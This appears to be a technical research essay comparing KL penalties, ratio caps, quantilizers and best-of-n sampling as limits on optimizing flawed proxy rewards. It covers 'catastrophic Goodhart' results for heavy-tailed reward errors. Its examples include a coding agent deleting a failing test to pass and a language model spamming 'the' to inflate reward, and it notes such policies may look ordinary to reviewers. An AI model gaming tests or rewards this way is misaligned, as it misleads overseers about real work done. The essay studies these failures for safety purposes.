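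The multiplier in that term is γ√2/(1 − γ)², where the discount factor γ gives later costs less weight. With γ at 0.99, a typical choice, the multiplier is about 14,000 and the discounted total cannot exceed 100 times the largest single-step cost. The certificate is therefore informative only if the average KL divergence is below about 0.00005 nats.

### A ratio cap limits KL divergence, but not the reverse

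A ratio cap of R limits KL divergence to ln R, since KL divergence never exceeds max-divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the more general result that Rényi divergence, which equals KL divergence at order 1, never decreases as the order rises.

They also show that, if the max-divergence is finite, the KL divergence equals it only when the policy is the base policy restricted to some set of actions, with the probabilities scaled up to total 1. A quantilizer has this form if its cut-off falls between two actions. A 0.1-quantilizer then has a KL divergence and a max-divergence of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. If the cut-off splits an action, the two can differ greatly. The coding agent's 0.1-quantilizer from earlier takes only part of the probability of repairing the code, and its KL divergence is 0.23 nats.

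A small KL divergence does not bound the density ratio, however small the divergence is. If a policy takes some action with probability *a* and the base policy takes it with probability *a*², the density ratio for that action is 1/*a*. If the policy also scales the base probabilities of all other actions by the same factor, the KL divergence is less than *a* × ln(1/*a*). As *a* approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit while the KL divergence falls to zero.

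With continuous actions, a single policy can have a small KL divergence from the base policy even though the ratio of their densities has no upper bound. Van Erven and Harremoës mention a pair of distributions that shows this, which we can apply to steering a car. The base policy's deviations from straight ahead, in degrees, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The new policy's deviations follow a double exponential distribution with density e^(−2|x|). Its average deviation is smaller, at 0.5 degrees compared with 0.8, and the KL divergence is 0.17 nats. But at ten degrees the new policy's density is about 27 trillion times the base policy's, and the ratio keeps growing at larger angles.

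Knowing the KL divergence can be enough to show that a policy breaks a ratio cap, but not that it satisfies one, unless the two policies are identical. If the true KL divergence is 10 nats, some action must be at least 22,026 times as likely as under the base policy. If it is 0.01 nats, the largest ratio could be almost anything.

### Unlikely outcomes and impossible ones

The best defence of KL divergence on this point comes from critics of how developers use it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL penalty can fail when the base policy is only a learned imitation of a trusted one. But they also say the penalty enforces closeness in a "safety-conscious" way, because it is high when the new policy often does something that the base policy would almost never do. They write that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy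 "remain very unlikely".

The case for KL divergence is good when the alternative is total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. A limit of 0.001 on that distance lets a policy do something once in a thousand times that the base policy would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected proxy reward gain probability, which is what a developer fears when the proxy is wrong. KL divergence at least penalizes added probability more heavily for actions that are rarer under the base policy.

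A small KL divergence does not guarantee that rare actions stay very unlikely. Cohen and colleagues train agents with total budgets of 10 and 20 nats, and at 10 nats a one-in-a-billion outcome can become likelier than not. Even at 1 nat, its probability can reach about 6%. Their budgets cover everything the agent does in an episode, so the one-in-a-billion chance should also be measured over a whole episode. The limits in the table apply unchanged to such outcomes.

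Their paper also uses the number e^10, in a way that can easily mislead. One of their agents, with a budget of 10 nats, played a teacher who mostly says nothing. They note that e^10 is about 22,000 and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would go that way. They conclude that the agent must be more than 10 nats from real teachers, even though it is within 10 nats of the model that imitates those teachers.

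This conversion holds for something the agent does every time, because a KL divergence of 10 nats then requires a base probability of at least one in 22,000. If the agent does it only half the time, the base probability can be as low as one in 1.9 billion. So with a KL divergence of 10 nats, a behaviour can become far more than 22,000 times likelier than before.

Later in the paper, Cohen and colleagues make the narrower claim that an outcome that is *impossible* under the base policy stays impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from it. This is true because giving such an outcome any probability makes the KL divergence infinite. In this one respect, a KL limit is as strict as a ratio cap.

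But almost no response is impossible for a language model. The function that turns its internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every response has one too, unless the developer blocks certain tokens or discards the least likely ones. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about ideal imitators, which can't rule out an action merely because they have never seen it. Developers can make some outcomes impossible by other means, such as denying the coding agent write access to the customer records, but then the access restriction prevents the harm, regardless of the KL divergence.

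Some responses are so improbable that a limit on KL divergence does protect against them in practice. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and the base model's log probability for the best one was about −1,340, or a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². Using that sequence 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. But this protection applies to an exact string, and most harms don't depend on exact wording. Protection against a harm depends on the base model's total probability for all the responses that would cause it, which can be vastly larger than the probability of any one of them.

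## Quantilizing, best-of-n sampling and KL penalties at the same KL divergence

A limit on KL divergence allows huge density ratios on rare actions, but whether a policy has them depends on how the developer produced it. Quantilizing, best-of-n sampling and KL penalties all move probability toward actions with a high proxy reward. Quantilizing and best-of-n sampling always cap the density ratio, while a KL-penalized policy with the same KL divergence may have no cap.

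### How each method reshapes the base policy

An action's rank u is the probability that the base policy picks an action with a lower proxy reward. If rewards are continuous, so that ties never happen, the rank of an action drawn from the base policy is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

A quantilizer's density ratio is 0 below rank 1 − q and 1/q above it. If there are no ties to split, its KL divergence and max-divergence are both ln(1/q).

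Best-of-n sampling draws n actions from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The winner's rank is below u only if all n ranks are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density ratio,

best-of-n ratio at rank u = n × uⁿ⁻¹,

which climbs smoothly from 0 for the worst action to n for the best. The cap of n also holds when rewards tie. The policy can only take an action that turned up among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n × base(a).

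The quantilizer's cost bound therefore applies to best-of-n sampling, with n in place of 1/q. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this bound to limit the damage from a faulty reward model. If the model misjudges a fraction ε of comparisons between two base-policy responses, it misjudges at most a fraction nε of comparisons between a best-of-n response and a base-policy response. This limit loosens as n grows, a problem that some newer variants of best-of-n sampling avoid.

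The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the actions it takes. For those actions, ln u averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For large n this is about one nat less than the max-divergence, ln n. The cap is then about 2.7 times e^KL.

Many papers on language models treated this formula as always exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a model has only two outputs, each with probability 1/2. Even a policy that always gives the better output has a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from this model, so best-of-n can't exceed that for any n. The formula gives 4.6 nats for n = 271. The paper proves that the formula is an upper bound when the number of possible responses is finite and no two have the same reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy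 Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to more general rewards and shows that it is exact if every response has a different reward and the rewards are continuously distributed.

The coding agent with the failing test is far from that ideal. Suppose it draws ten actions and keeps the one with the highest expected proxy reward. It deletes the test if deletion is among the ten draws, which has probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The true KL divergence is 0.22 nats, but the formula gives 1.40.

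The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is more accurate for long responses. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely response. With n = 271, the error is certain to be below 0.01 nats if δ is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. That condition usually holds for a page of text but never for a yes-or-no answer.

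A KL-penalized policy weights actions by the size of their reward, not just their rank. To derive it, define

Z = Σ base(a) × exp(U(a)/β)

optimum(a) = base(a) × exp(U(a)/β) / Z.

Substituting these into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives, for any policy,

expected U − β × KL(policy, base) = β ln Z − β × KL(policy, optimum).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero when the policy equals the optimum and negative otherwise. So this optimum is the KL-penalized policy. A policy with the same KL divergence and a higher expected proxy reward would score higher on the objective than the optimum, so no such policy exists.

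Its density ratio is exp(U/β)/Z. This keeps growing with reward, so it has a cap only if the reward has a maximum.

### The three methods at 4.6 nats

Suppose that the proxy rewards of the base policy's actions follow a standard normal distribution, and that each method has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The quantilizer then has q = 0.01, and best-of-n sampling needs an n of about 271.

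The KL-penalized policy multiplies a standard normal density by exp(U/β), which shifts its mean to 1/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence of the shifted distribution from the original is 1/(2β²), which equals 4.6 when β is about 0.33.

| | Quantilizer (q = 0.01) | Best-of-n (n = 271) | KL-penalized (β = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at reward 0 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.01 |
| Density ratio at reward 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 4.3 |
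| Density ratio at reward 3 | 100 | 188 | 90 |
| Density ratio at reward 4 | 100 | 269 | 1,900 |
| Density ratio at reward 6 | 100 | 271 | 810,000 |
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 271 | none |
| Mean proxy reward | 2.67 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| Chance of a reward above 6 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3.7 million | 1 in 660 |

Under the base policy, the chance of taking an action with a reward above 6 is almost exactly one in a billion. If every such action does $1 billion of damage and nothing else does any, the base policy's expected cost is about $1 per decision. The expected cost rises to about $100 for the quantilizer, $270 for best-of-n sampling and $1.5 million for the KL-penalized policy. A KL divergence of 4.6 nats allows far worse, since it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 25%. The rewards in this example are normally distributed, which is fairly favorable for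 a KL penalty, and the penalty gives much less protection when rewards are heavy-tailed.

Half of the actions that the KL-penalized policy takes have a density ratio above 100, because the ratio passes 100 at a reward of 3.03, which is also the policy's mean reward.

By giving up a cap, the developer gains 0.37 standard deviations of proxy reward over the quantilizer and 0.19 over best-of-n sampling. That seems a poor trade, because either method can make up the difference while keeping its largest ratio in the hundreds. A quantilizer with q = 0.0032 also averages 3.03, with a cap of about 317, and best-of-n sampling reaches the same average with n = 500. Their KL divergences are higher, at 5.8 and 5.2 nats, so they look less efficient than the KL-penalized policy on a chart of reward against KL divergence, but that chart doesn't show that the KL-penalized policy's ratios have no limit.

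The ordering also depends on how the developer measures improvement. A common measure is the win rate, the chance that a response from the new policy scores higher than one from the base policy. In this example, the win rate by the proxy reward is 99.5% for the quantilizer, 99.6% for best-of-n sampling and 98.4% for the KL-penalized policy. The KL-penalized policy takes ordinary actions more often, and its higher mean comes partly from a few extreme scores. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-n sampling had a better win rate than KL-penalized reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. Imperfect training could explain that result, but even perfect training would produce it with rewards like those in this example.

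### When bounded rewards supply a cap

Real reward functions often have a lowest and a highest value. If they differ by R, then Z is at least exp(lowest U/β), and so

KL-penalized ratio ≤ exp(R/β).

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the same exponential limit, up to a constant factor. How useful the limit is depends on β. With R = 10 and β = 1, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so an action with a base probability of one in a billion stays below one in 45,000. With β = 0.1, the limit is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, which doesn't constrain that action at all, because its probability can't rise more than a billionfold anyway. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.05, the value Lambert gives for open-instruct, the limit is about 485 million, which would still allow the action a probability of just under one half.

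The largest ratio can be much smaller than the limit of exp(R/β). It gets close to that limit only if nearly all of the base policy's actions score near the bottom of the range and the top scores are extremely rare. If the base policy's rewards are spread evenly over the range, the largest ratio is close to R/β. For R = 10, that is about 10 with β = 1 and 100 with β = 0.1.

A common simplification in the theory is to assume that proxy rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption and argues that it loses little generality because one can replace each reward with its rank. This is true for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking. For a KL-penalized policy, however, the replacement changes the policy and caps its density ratio. At a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, a KL-penalized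 policy trained on ranks has a maximum density ratio of about 272, and its density ratio is nearly the same as that of best-of-271 at every rank.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a variant of best-of-n sampling in which n is one plus a Poisson random variable. For uniform rewards, they find that its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalized policy's at the same mean reward. But with normal rewards, best-of-n sampling and a KL penalty can behave very differently in the upper tail, as the example above shows.

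Most of the difference between the three methods disappears when rewards are pass-or-fail. All passing responses have the same reward, so a KL-penalized policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. That factor can't exceed 1 divided by the base policy's pass rate, however small β is. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the base policy restricted to passing responses. A quantilizer with q equal to the pass rate gives this same restricted policy, and best-of-n sampling approaches it as n grows.

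Suppose the coding agent's reward goes to finished attempts instead of kinds of action. The base policy passes 46% of the time, 45% by a successful repair and 1% by deleting the test. The largest possible ratio is 1/0.46, or about 2.2, so deletion can rise to 2.2% at most. On a harder task, where successful repair and deletion each happen once in a million attempts, the largest possible ratio is 500,000. The agent could then delete the test half the time.

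### Policies that miss the optimum

The exponential formula describes the best possible policy under the objective, but training may not reach it. Khalaf and colleagues explain that nobody can compute this policy directly for a language model, because finding the right probability for the next token requires adding up weighted probabilities over every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

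One could instead use rejection sampling, which draws responses from the base model and accepts each with probability proportional to its density ratio, repeating until one is accepted. On average, this takes as many draws as the largest ratio. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, point out that the number of draws needed to simulate a KL-penalized policy can therefore be exponential in R/β. With R = 10, it could take 22,000 draws per response at β = 1, which requires a lot of compute but is possible, and far too many to be feasible at β = 0.1.

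Developers therefore rely on gradual training, but the cap of exp(R/β) is guaranteed only for the exact optimum, and a policy trained close to it may exceed the cap. By the identity used to derive the optimum, a policy that falls short of the best achievable objective by some amount has a KL divergence *from the optimum* of that amount divided by β. A small KL divergence doesn't limit how many times more likely an action can be under the trained policy than under the optimum. With β = 1, a policy with a shortfall of 0.0128 can take an action with probability one in a thousand when the optimum takes it with probability one in a billion.

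Some training algorithms would not produce the exponential formula even if they converged fully. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that the policies this training settles on combine the reward and the base policy by a different rule. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so the penalty weakens as the policy concentrates on one answer. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.1 at a pass rate of 99%. The effective β therefore falls fivefold between those pass rates, and a cap calculated from the β in the configuration file would be wrong.

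When β is zero, as in many recent runs, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. How large the density ratios become then depends on which responses the search finds and when the developer stops it.

### The square-root law

KL divergence does limit how much proxy reward a policy can gain, provided that high rewards are rare enough under the base policy. In experiments with reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, Leo Gao and colleagues found that the gain in proxy reward grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence. Mroueh showed that, for any training method, the gain is at most proportional to this square root if the base policy's rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are at least as light as those of some normal distribution. Mroueh and Nitsure keep this condition in a later version of the paper.

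The identity for the KL-penalized objective gives a short proof. Measure rewards from the base policy's mean, so that a policy's expected U is its gain. Since KL(policy, optimum) is never negative, every policy satisfies

gain ≤ β × KL(policy, base) + β ln Z

for every positive β. If the rewards are sub-Gaussian with scale σ (for a normal distribution, its standard deviation), β ln Z is at most σ²/(2β). The right side is then smallest at β = σ/√(2 KL), which gives

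gain ≤ σ × √(2 KL).

At 4.6 nats, the ceiling on the gain in reward is 3.03 standard deviations. With normal rewards, the KL-penalized policy reaches this ceiling, best-of-n sampling reaches 94% of it and the quantilizer reaches 88%. Doubling the ceiling takes four times the KL divergence, so a gain of 6 standard deviations requires at least about 18 nats. No algorithm can exceed the ceiling unless the distribution of rewards under the base policy changes.

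The square-root law depends heavily on the tails of the reward distribution. Suppose the base policy's rewards follow an exponential distribution, which also has a standard deviation of 1 but makes high values much more common. At the same 4.6 nats, the gain is 4.6 for the quantilizer, 5.2 for best-of-n sampling and 6.6 for the KL-penalized policy. The quantilizer's gain equals its KL divergence at every q, so doubling the divergence doubles the gain. For tails between normal and exponential, Mroueh's bound includes both the square-root term and a term proportional to KL divergence.

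Mroueh suggests that developers who want to exceed the square-root ceiling could look for a base model whose rewards have heavier tails. This is good advice if the high scores reflect real quality, but the law concerns the proxy reward U, and a heavy upper tail in U can come from the error X as easily as from the true utility V.

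## Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

If the heavy upper tail of the proxy reward comes from the error X, a limit on KL divergence can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while being no more useful than the base policy.

### Light and heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, however small, the chance of exceeding x stays above e^(−ax) once x is large enough. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Power laws, log-normal distributions and Student's t-distributions are heavy-tailed. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, though the exponential is the borderline case.

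| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ |
| Exponential, e^(−x) | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Stretched exponential, e^(−√x) | 0.04 | 0.00005 |
| Power law, x⁻² | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A heavy tail shows up in a sample as a few enormous values. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with 10,000 from a heavy-tailed Lomax distribution. The normal draws span less than 10, while the Lomax draws reach about 400.

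The border lies at the exponential because of how KL divergence grows when rare events are made more likely. Raising an event's probability from a tiny base value p to a small value a adds about a × ln(a/p) nats of KL divergence. If the event is a reward above x, the change also adds at least about a × x to the mean reward. Each unit of extra reward therefore requires roughly ln(1/p)/x nats, ignoring a smaller term in ln a. For a normal distribution this ratio is about x/2, so it grows as rewards become more extreme. For an exponential distribution it stays at 1. For heavy-tailed distributions it falls toward zero as x grows. With the power law x⁻², for example, it is 2 ln(x)/x, which is 0.09 nats at a reward of 100 and 0.00003 nats at a reward of a million.

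### Theorem 1

Kwa and colleagues' first theorem makes this precise for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards with a finite mean. We first shift the rewards so that their mean is zero. Let p(t) be the base probability of a reward above a threshold t, and let c be a number smaller than t. We then scale up the probabilities of all rewards above t by one factor, so that they total c/t, and scale down all the others by another factor.

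This moves a probability of c/t − p(t) from rewards that average less than zero to rewards that average more than t. So

rise in the mean > t × (c/t − p(t)) = c − t × p(t).

The last term goes to zero as t grows, because the base distribution has a finite mean. The mean therefore rises by at least about c.

The KL divergence has one term for the rewards above t and one for the rest:

KL = (c/t) × ln[(c/t)/p(t)] + (1 − c/t) × ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − p(t))]

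As t grows, the term for the ordinary rewards goes to zero, because 1 − c/t and 1 − p(t) both approach 1. The term for the high rewards is less than (c/t) × ln(1/p(t)), since c/t is below 1. Because the tail is heavy, for any positive a, p(t) > e^(−at) once t is large enough, so ln(1/p(t)) < at and the term is less than ac. We can make a as small as we like, so this term goes to zero too. Since c was arbitrary, no KL limit above zero bounds the mean.

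If a proxy reward is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x⁻² under the base policy, its mean is 2. Rewards above one million have a probability of 10⁻¹² and average two million. If the new policy earns such a reward once in 10,000 attempts, its mean reward is 0.9999 × 2 + 0.0001 × 2,000,000, or about 202. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.0017 nats. The table repeats this calculation with c = 100 and different thresholds.

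| Threshold t | Probability above t (new policy) | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) | Density ratio above t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 202 | 0.13 | 10⁶ |
| 10⁶ | 0.0001 | 202 | 0.0017 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 202 | 0.0000024 | 10¹¹ |

Raising β doesn't help. Even with β at one million, the penalty in the last row is only 2.4, against a gain in reward of 200. The KL-penalized objective has no maximum here, because a larger c with a high enough threshold always scores better. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because its normalizing constant Z, the base policy's average of exp(U/β), is infinite for every β.

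Such a policy would also be hard to spot. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the blog post where these researchers first presented the result, notes that the policy almost always matches the base policy, so someone who saw only its actions might not be able to tell the two apart. For the policy in the middle row of the table, a reviewer who read 1,000 responses would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

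### From rewards to language models

Theorem 1 is about a distribution of rewards, but a language model chooses tokens. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models by constructing a new distribution of responses. It raises the probability of every response whose reward is above the threshold by the same factor, and lowers the probability of every other response by the same factor. The relative probabilities within each group don't change, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions of responses is exactly the KL divergence between the two distributions of rewards. A policy produces the new distribution exactly if it picks each token with the probability that the token comes next under that distribution, given the text so far.

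This last step relies on a language model having full control over its text, since each token it chooses is appended. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that trades on a market or operates a website, because random events it doesn't control also affect what happens.

By Theorem 2, if V is light-tailed under the base policy, a bounded KL divergence keeps the mean of V bounded, and the mean approaches its base value as the KL divergence goes to zero. For example, if V has a standard normal distribution, the square-root law implies that a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats can change the mean of V by at most 0.06.

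Corollary 1 combines the theorems for the case where V is light-tailed and the error makes U heavy-tailed. In that case, there are policies whose proxy reward grows without limit while their KL divergence goes to zero and their true utility falls back to the base policy's level or below. In the middle row of the table, the proxy reward rises by 200 and true utility by at most 0.06. The corollary holds even if the error depends on utility.

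Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reader of *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic*, the 2023 post that began this work, objected to the name, saying that ending up no better than before isn't very bad and that a company might take the result as reassurance that optimizing does no harm. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network trained on a second task loses its ability on the first.

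The objection to the name is fair, but it would be wrong to take reassurance from it. True utility stays near its base value only if it is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that otherwise it could fall without limit. If the actions that score above a million also do harm, the policy in the middle row does 100 million times as much of that harm as the base policy.

### The same rewards under a ratio cap

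A ratio cap limits how much a policy can gain from a heavy tail. With a cap of 100, no policy has a higher mean reward than the 0.01-quantilizer. For the power law, the top 1% are the rewards above 10, and their mean is 20. In general, the highest possible mean under a cap of R is 2√R, so a mean of 202 requires a cap of at least about 10,200.

The policy from Theorem 1 is milder than the quantilizer by KL divergence but more extreme by mean reward. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a mean reward of 20. The policy from Theorem 1 has a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats and a mean reward of 202.

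Best-of-100 sampling has the same cap and averages about 17.7. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for tails that fall like e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1, the reward of best-of-n sampling grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ). The paper concludes that best-of-n sampling doesn't produce the runaway growth that a KL limit permits.

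### When selection stops being useful

A bounded proxy reward does not guarantee a useful policy. Theorem 5 concerns a policy that follows the base policy but keeps only actions whose proxy reward is above some threshold. A quantilizer does the same, and a higher threshold corresponds to a smaller q. If the true utility V and the error X are independent, and X has a much heavier tail, then the average true utility of the selected actions approaches the base policy's average as the threshold rises.

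An action with V = v needs an error of at least t − v to clear the threshold t. If the probability of an error above x falls as x⁻² and the threshold is 1,000, an action with V = 3 is (1000/997)², or about 1.006, times as likely to clear it as an action with V = 0, so selecting actions that clear the threshold barely favors high V. If errors were standard normal and the threshold were 10, the action with V = 3 would be about 170 billion times as likely to clear it as the action with V = 0.

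The proof also has to rule out high scores that come mostly from V, or from moderately large values of both V and the error. Scores that come mostly from V are too rare to matter because V's tail is much lighter. Scores that need both to be fairly large are rare because, for most heavy-tailed distributions, when the sum of two independent draws is very large, one draw nearly always accounts for most of it.

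Suppose V has a standard normal distribution. The table gives a quantilizer's average V when the errors follow the power law and when they are standard normal.

| q | Ratio cap | Average V, power-law errors | Average V, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.20 | 1.88 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 2.80 |

The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds in every row, so heavy-tailed errors don't make it unsafe in that sense. But with such errors, lowering q eventually makes the quantilizer useless while also weakening its safety guarantee. For power-law errors, going from q = 0.2 to q = 0.0001 allows 2,000 times as much harm and gives up nearly all of the benefit. Under a KL limit, a developer can end up with the policy from Theorem 1, which has no useful cap on harm and gains almost no utility.

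Kwa and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they simulated best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536 and 100 trials at each setting. They gave true utility twice the standard deviation of the error, so that utility dominated in ordinary conditions. Utility kept rising when the errors were normal. When they were log-normal or Student's t, it usually peaked at n between about 100 and 1,000 and then declined. Utility never rose noticeably with errors from a Lévy distribution, which has a tail too heavy for a finite mean.

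### Independent errors with light tails

If the error is independent of utility and its tail is light enough, a KL penalty works as intended. The KL-penalized policy multiplies each base probability by exp(U/β), and since U = X + V this factor splits in two:

new density of (X, V) ∝ [base(X) × exp(X/β)] × [base(V) × exp(V/β)]

Error and utility therefore remain independent, and V has the same distribution as if the developer had optimized V itself with the same β. As β falls, the mean of V rises toward the highest value V can take, or grows without limit if V has no upper limit (Theorem 4).

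Some of the KL divergence still goes toward raising the error instead of V. Suppose the error X and V are both standard normal and β is 0.5. The policy raises each by 2, for a KL divergence of 4 nats. Optimizing V directly would raise V by the same amount with a KL divergence of 2 nats. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead, V still rises by 2, but the KL divergence is 20 nats.

Theorem 4 assumes only that the error X has light tails, which isn't quite enough. The formula requires the average of exp(X/β) to be finite. For normal or bounded errors, it is finite for every β. If X has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, it is finite only for β above 1. As β falls toward 1, the average error and the KL divergence grow without limit, but the weight on V approaches exp(V), so the mean of a standard normal V approaches only 1. Allowing a larger KL divergence can't raise that mean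 above 1. The theorem therefore requires the stronger assumption that exp(aX) has a finite average for every positive a. Theorem 6, its counterpart for selection above a threshold, does rule out exponential tails.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the corresponding cases for best-of-n sampling when true utility is bounded and the error is independent. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are correct, with utility 1, and half are wrong, with utility 0. As n grows, the share of correct answers approaches 100% if the errors are normal. If they are Laplace (exponential in both directions) with a scale of 1, the share approaches e/(1 + e), or about 73%. If they follow a Student's t distribution, it returns to 50%.

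An experiment may not reveal which case applies. In simulations with n up to 512, performance clearly declined every time the errors followed a Student's t distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails). With 30 degrees of freedom, performance was still rising at n = 512, even though in theory it must eventually fall.

### Errors that depend on utility

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. A commenter on *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic* points out that smiles ordinarily indicate that people are happy, but not in a world full of smiling mannequins. Strong optimization moves a policy into situations where the proxy relates to utility differently, and random noise is a poor model of that change.

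The independence assumption can't be weakened to require only that the error be light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Let utility V be standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise there is no error. A score above 10 can come from an action with V above 10, which has a probability of 8 × 10⁻²⁴, or from an ordinary action with V between −1 and 1 and a large error, which has a probability of about 4 in 10 million. Nearly all the top scores therefore go to ordinary actions, and the average V of the selected actions approaches 1 as the score threshold rises. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection still favors higher V among the ordinary actions.) If the error had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, the average V would grow without limit, so selection fails here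 because the proxy is more accurate on the best actions.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano and Ishibashi (2026) show that wrong answers can also win best-of-n sampling despite a lower average score, if their scores vary enough. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and scores follow normal distributions, which don't have heavy tails. Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Then 62% of the answers that score above 1 are correct, but only 25% of those above 3 and about 0.02% of those above 6.

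Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal and their spread depends on utility, best-of-n sampling ends up at whatever level of utility has the largest spread. When they gave the worst responses the noisiest scores, strong selection did worse than picking at random. In one of the failing cases, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs of responses correctly.

Dependence between reward errors and true performance probably explains an apparent conflict between the theorems and earlier experiments. Leo Gao and colleagues found that optimizing a reward model eventually lowers true performance, which shouldn't happen if the errors are independent of true performance and have light enough tails. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that responses with large errors tend to have features people dislike. They also allow that the OpenAI reward models used in those experiments may have had heavier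 tails than the open models they tested.

### Whether training finds these policies

Theorem 1 shows that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show training will find them. When the reward is heavy-tailed, many policies score highly on a KL-penalized objective. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and KL divergence than to shrink the KL divergence to zero. True utility might then increase as well.

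They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits raise the proxy reward a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Once the proxy reward is large, nearly all of it comes from exploits, so to stay at the KL target, the policy loses less proxy reward by lowering quality than by exploiting less often. They expect true utility to end up near the base policy's level. The argument relies on a toy model, though the direction of the incentive seems right.

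Kwa and colleagues also tested this by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a KL target of 0.5. A reward model's score served as the true utility, and the proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how many times the word "the" appeared. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later its output was almost entirely "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. So ordinary training can find this kind of exploit when the error is easy to discover. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

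Zhang and colleagues made a reward heavy-tailed without adding new error. They raised a small reward model's scores to a power of up to 10, keeping the sign. With an eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores and evaluated the results with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the stronger reward model's scores rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved further from the base policy. Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences avoided the collapse.

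Raising scores to a power this way doesn't change their order, so this kind of heavy tail doesn't affect a quantilizer or best-of-n sampling.

### Tails of learned reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that the chat model Llama 7B had written. The Pythia scores looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Because Llama is a much more realistic base policy than random tokens, Kwa and colleagues judged Starling's tail to be light.

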